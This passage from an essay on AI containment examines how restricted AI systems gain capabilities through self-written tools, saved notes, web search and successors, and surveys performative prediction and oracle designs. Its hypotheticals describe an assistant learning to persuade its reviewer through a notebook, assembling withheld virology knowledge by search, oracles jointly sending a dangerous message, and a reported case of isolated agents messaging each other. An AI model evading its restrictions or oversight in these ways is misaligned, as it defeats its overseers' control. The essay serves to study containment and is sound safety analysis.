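*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no tools and keeps the ones it writes. One part of the system works out which tools are missing, another writes them and a third uses them. The system later merges tools that do the same job. It wrote 97 tools while answering the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its most used tools included a web search, a program that fetches the text of a web page, and a calculator.

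The system scored 48.0 percent on that exam, while Gemini 3 Pro, the model it runs on, scored 45.8 with web search and Python. It gained about 15 to 17 points on two tests that depend heavily on finding information. The tools also helped in new subjects. On a separate science test, the system scored 80.2 percent using its exam tools without writing new ones, compared with 76.5 when it started with no tools.

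Another comparison suggests why keeping tools helps. On 200 questions, a version running on GPT-5 scored between 47.5 and 51.5 percent with saved tools, while GPT-5 scored 40 percent when it wrote new code for each question. About 82 percent of the new code ran successfully, compared with more than 99 percent of the calls to saved tools. These are a company's results for its own product, but it makes sense that a program that has already worked is likely to work again.

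Li and colleagues also published the tools. An agent that could never have written one of these programs can now download and run it, so the program is new to that agent's *E*(*t*).

An agent's notes can also loosen its restriction. *ReCreate* (2026) describes methods that let an agent decide what to store, revise and discard between tasks. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), which studied agents that fix security flaws, concludes that stored experience mainly raises the best performance an agent can reach, while tools the agent makes mainly improve its efficiency. If that holds for other kinds of work, developers should worry at least as much about an agent's notes as about the tools it makes.

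Suppose the laboratory erases the assistant's memory every night so that it can't learn how to persuade its reviewer. The assistant also has to keep a notebook. One day it records that the reviewer approved nine of the last ten proposals that included a table of costs. The next morning it reads this and adds a table of costs to its new proposal. After six months, the notebook may contain most of what the erasure was meant to keep the assistant from learning.

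Agents often write poor tools. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build tools from a general description of the need, and found that small early flaws led to a steep drop in performance later. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), a new tool is often a brittle script that the agent has to refine through use. Such flaws might help keep a restriction in place for a while, but researchers are working hard to remove them.

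The agents in these experiments were not forbidden to do anything. The results show that a model can supply functions its developers didn't give it, but not how often a restricted model would do so against its developers' wishes.

### Text from outside

Text can give a model facts that it could not have worked out. Deep Ignorance used preselected text to supply the missing facts. An AI with a search tool chooses its own text, and what it finds can improve its next search.

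Suppose the laboratory assistant knows no virology and is trying to find out why a certain protein matters. It reads in a paper that the protein sits on the surface of lung cells. It searches for more and learns that some viruses use the protein to enter the cell, so it looks up those viruses. After a dozen searches, its prompt contains a basic introduction to the subject its makers withheld. Language models can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, which Siddiqui and colleagues call in-context learning, so the assistant might pick up a skill from the text as well as facts.

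A filter could block hazardous pages before the model reads them, but the filters that companies use are classifiers, which make mistakes. A filter that checks one page at a time might also let all 12 pages through if each was harmless by itself. To prevent that, it would have to check each page together with everything the assistant had already read.

The laboratory could instead give the assistant a fixed library of approved papers. The assistant would then miss new research, a serious drawback in a fast-moving field. The library would also have to stay fixed, because if the assistant could save its own summaries there, it could gradually assemble the course in virology from papers the laboratory had approved separately.

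Removing a system's search tool doesn't prevent it from searching the internet if it can write programs and still has an internet connection. Li and colleagues' system started without a search tool and wrote one.

### Less restricted successors

People may use a restricted system's results to build a system without the restriction. This can happen without deception, and even if the restricted system has no goal of creating a successor.

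Suppose the laboratory assistant isn't allowed to improve itself but discovers a faster way to search through possible molecules. The laboratory publishes the method, and an AI company finds that it also speeds up the training of general models. While still restricted, the assistant has helped somebody build an AI that can improve itself.

The results might also make successors safer. In his comments on Arbital, Christiano points out that better tools for AI research could increase or reduce people's understanding and control of the systems they build, depending on the tools. If the assistant discovered a better way to inspect neural networks, for example, its makers might be glad for other companies to use it.

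Programming agents are a more direct case, because they write software and are partly made of it. One such agent, the Darwin-Gödel Machine, repeatedly rewrites the program around a language model and tests each change on programming problems. A rule that only forbids a model from changing its own parameters would allow this kind of self-improvement.

Xia and colleagues suggest that agents save useful tools for future tasks, and that developers train new models to create tools and alter their own surrounding software. Li and colleagues imagine agents that practise on a huge range of tasks before release and start work with a library of reliable tools. If developers do this, what current agents produce will become part of later agents.

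How much this matters depends on how much sooner the successor arrives. If a company would have needed 24 months to build it and the assistant's results speed up the work by 20 percent, the company will need 20 months. The restriction is then useful for four fewer months. A laboratory could prevent this by keeping its results secret, but that would also keep them from other medical researchers. It could instead publish the new molecules and keep only the search method secret, which would withhold less from those researchers.

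### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the world even if it is only a number. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their other examples include traffic forecasts, which change the routes drivers take, and crime predictions, which change where police patrol.

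Developers usually respond by retraining the model on the new outcomes, but the retrained model then changes the outcomes again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this cycle stabilizes.

Suppose a shop's daily umbrella sales equal 10 plus half the number forecast, because the manager displays more umbrellas when the forecast is higher. If the first forecast is 0, the shop sells 10. The forecaster learns from this and predicts 10, so the shop sells 15. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each one is half as far from 20 as the one before, so they approach 20. A forecast of 20 is correct, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20, so retraining would no longer change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast "performatively stable".

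They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss measures the model's errors. A lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point is given by γ, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. If the shop's forecaster uses squared error, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1. Sales change by half as much as the forecast, so ε is ½ and the condition holds.

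If sales were 10 plus 1.5 times the forecast, ε would be 1.5. After a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts would be 10, 25, 47.5 and so on, without limit. Other forecasts go back and forth. If an app predicts a clear road, everyone may take that road and block it. If the app then predicts a jam, everyone may stay away. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version of this in which no stable forecast exists.

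Retraining doesn't always find the forecast with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same formula applies to a bank. Suppose 70 percent of a group of borrowers would repay if the bank forecast 50 percent, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises repayment by one point because the bank offers better terms. Retraining settles at a forecast of about 72.2 percent, which matches the share who repay. But a forecast of 75 percent has a slightly smaller average squared error, 0.2000 instead of 0.2006, although only 72.5 percent repay. The higher forecast overstates repayment, but it also makes repayment more common and therefore easier to predict.

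If a bank tried several forecasters and kept the one with the smallest error, it would keep the one that exaggerates. LawZero's rule against choosing between versions of its Predictor by their accuracy in use is meant to prevent this kind of selection.

A system's influence on the world loosens its restriction only if it adds something to *E*(*t*) that the system can use to reach *f*. The umbrella forecaster, for example, doubles the shop's sales but gains no new ability.

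A restricted system's forecast about its own work could lead people to loosen its restriction. Suppose the laboratory assistant predicts that a project will take 14 months with a human reviewer and nine months without one. After reading this, the managers replace the reviewer with a simple automatic check, and the project takes nine months. The forecast was accurate, and the assistant may not have been trying to influence anyone. But if the laboratory relied on the reviewer to keep the assistant away from certain equipment, it has lost that protection.

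The convergence theorem is little reassurance here, because the assistant's forecasts might converge and be perfectly accurate in a laboratory where nobody reviews anything. The theorem also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of outcomes, whatever came before it. That may not hold in the laboratory, where a reviewer who has taken another job won't come back just because the assistant changes its forecast. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions of the theory to effects that develop over time and to training data that come partly from earlier models. With such data, retraining converges if the share generated by models is small enough.

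When people publish what language models write, that text can become training data for later models. This could carry a forbidden skill from one model to the next, but knowledge can also disappear. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that models repeatedly trained on generated text can lose some of the variety in the original data, a problem researchers call "model collapse".

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

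An AI that gains nothing from influencing people has less reason to try. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions and receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random process chooses between two procedures:

- Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward, and people then read the answer.
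- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits to see what happens in the world, then rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and *S* is a score such as minus the squared error. The oracle can't gain reward by influencing its readers, so its best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

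This makes some answers wrong once people read them. If nobody sees the umbrella forecast, the shop sells 10, so the oracle should answer 10. When the manager reads that answer, the shop sells 15, and more training won't correct the error.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found this error in a small experiment with 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the correct hidden forecast is 6, but if people read that forecast, the profit rises to 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but stayed above zero for those people read. A forecaster retrained on the published cases would settle at 10.5 for the same company and be exactly right, but only because its forecast had raised the profit by 75 percent.

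The error can even be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. If the oracle predicts a fire and the staff repair the wiring in response, the prediction is wrong because it helped prevent the fire.

The design limits people to questions whose answers a machine can score. If the question is whether a treatment works and the answer is hidden, the laboratory must still test the treatment and give the scorer the result. Nobody may then ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. Training can also be slow. If the system hides one answer in 100 and the oracle needs 1,000 scored examples, people must ask 100,000 questions.

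*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides answers only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so people could read every real answer. But the AI would have to predict correctly what happens when nobody reads its answers, without real examples to learn from. LawZero has the same difficulty with its hypothetical questions.

A perfect counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence people, but its answers can still help them build a less restricted successor. For example, they could use an honest answer about how much computation a new training method would save.

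### Limiting the length of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. With two possible answers, yes and no, it transmits one bit of information, so it could hardly write a program or a persuasive speech.

The format also limits what the oracle can be used for. Choosing one molecule from a list of about a million takes 20 bits, which is manageable. Describing a new protein of 100 amino acids takes about 432 bits, because each position could hold any of 20 amino acids. If people thought that only messages of up to five bits were safe, they would need 87 answers to get the full description of the protein.

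Combining answers creates a new danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. If people can't score the first answer until they have both, each oracle might provide half of a dangerous message that neither could send alone. To prevent this, people must break a problem into small questions and check each answer before asking the next. This may work for a mathematical proof, but not as well for a protein, because half of its description is hard to test.

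People do read these answers, so the oracle could still make a forecast come true by choosing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it.

In return, the low-bandwidth oracle can handle questions that no automatic scorer could judge. Suppose a charity asks which research project will do the most good. It could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The charity would have to pay for the second project to evaluate the recommendation.

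### Reviewing and retesting

A laboratory could apply the review Mateusz requires for experiments to every tool and note the assistant saves. But reviewing each item separately can miss dangerous combinations. The installer and the password in the earlier example would each have passed.

Checking combinations of tools quickly becomes impractical. The 97 tools that Li and colleagues' system wrote form 4,656 pairs, which would take a reviewer 388 hours at five minutes a pair. They also form 147,440 groups of three.

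A laboratory could avoid most of this work by deleting every tool and note at the end of each job, as Drexler recommended. In the comparison on 200 questions, the system scored 7.5 to 11.5 percentage points lower when it had to write fresh code each time, which gives a rough idea of how much performance would drop.

Keeping a small, fixed library of tools might hurt performance less. Li and colleagues saved copies of the toolset at several points during the exam and tested each copy on 200 questions, without letting the system write more tools. Performance improved sharply between the copies saved 10 and 40 percent of the way through, and much less after that. A laboratory could therefore let the assistant write tools for a while, review them and then stop it from adding more. This limit would hurt performance more if the work changed. Late in the exam, when the questions moved from mainly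 mathematics to social science and other subjects, the system wrote a burst of new tools.

Developers could use the same method to retest a restriction, by testing each saved copy of the system for the forbidden capability, together with its current tools, notes and databases. They would have to leave tool-writing switched on during the test, or they would miss whatever the system was about to build. If they tested every 90 days, a new weakness would go undetected for 45 days on average, even if each test caught every weakness present. They should therefore also test whenever the system gets a new tool or a new kind of work.

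Developers can test an AI system only in the surroundings they know about. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged messages during a security test, according to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Testing each agent alone could not have covered everything the agents might do together.
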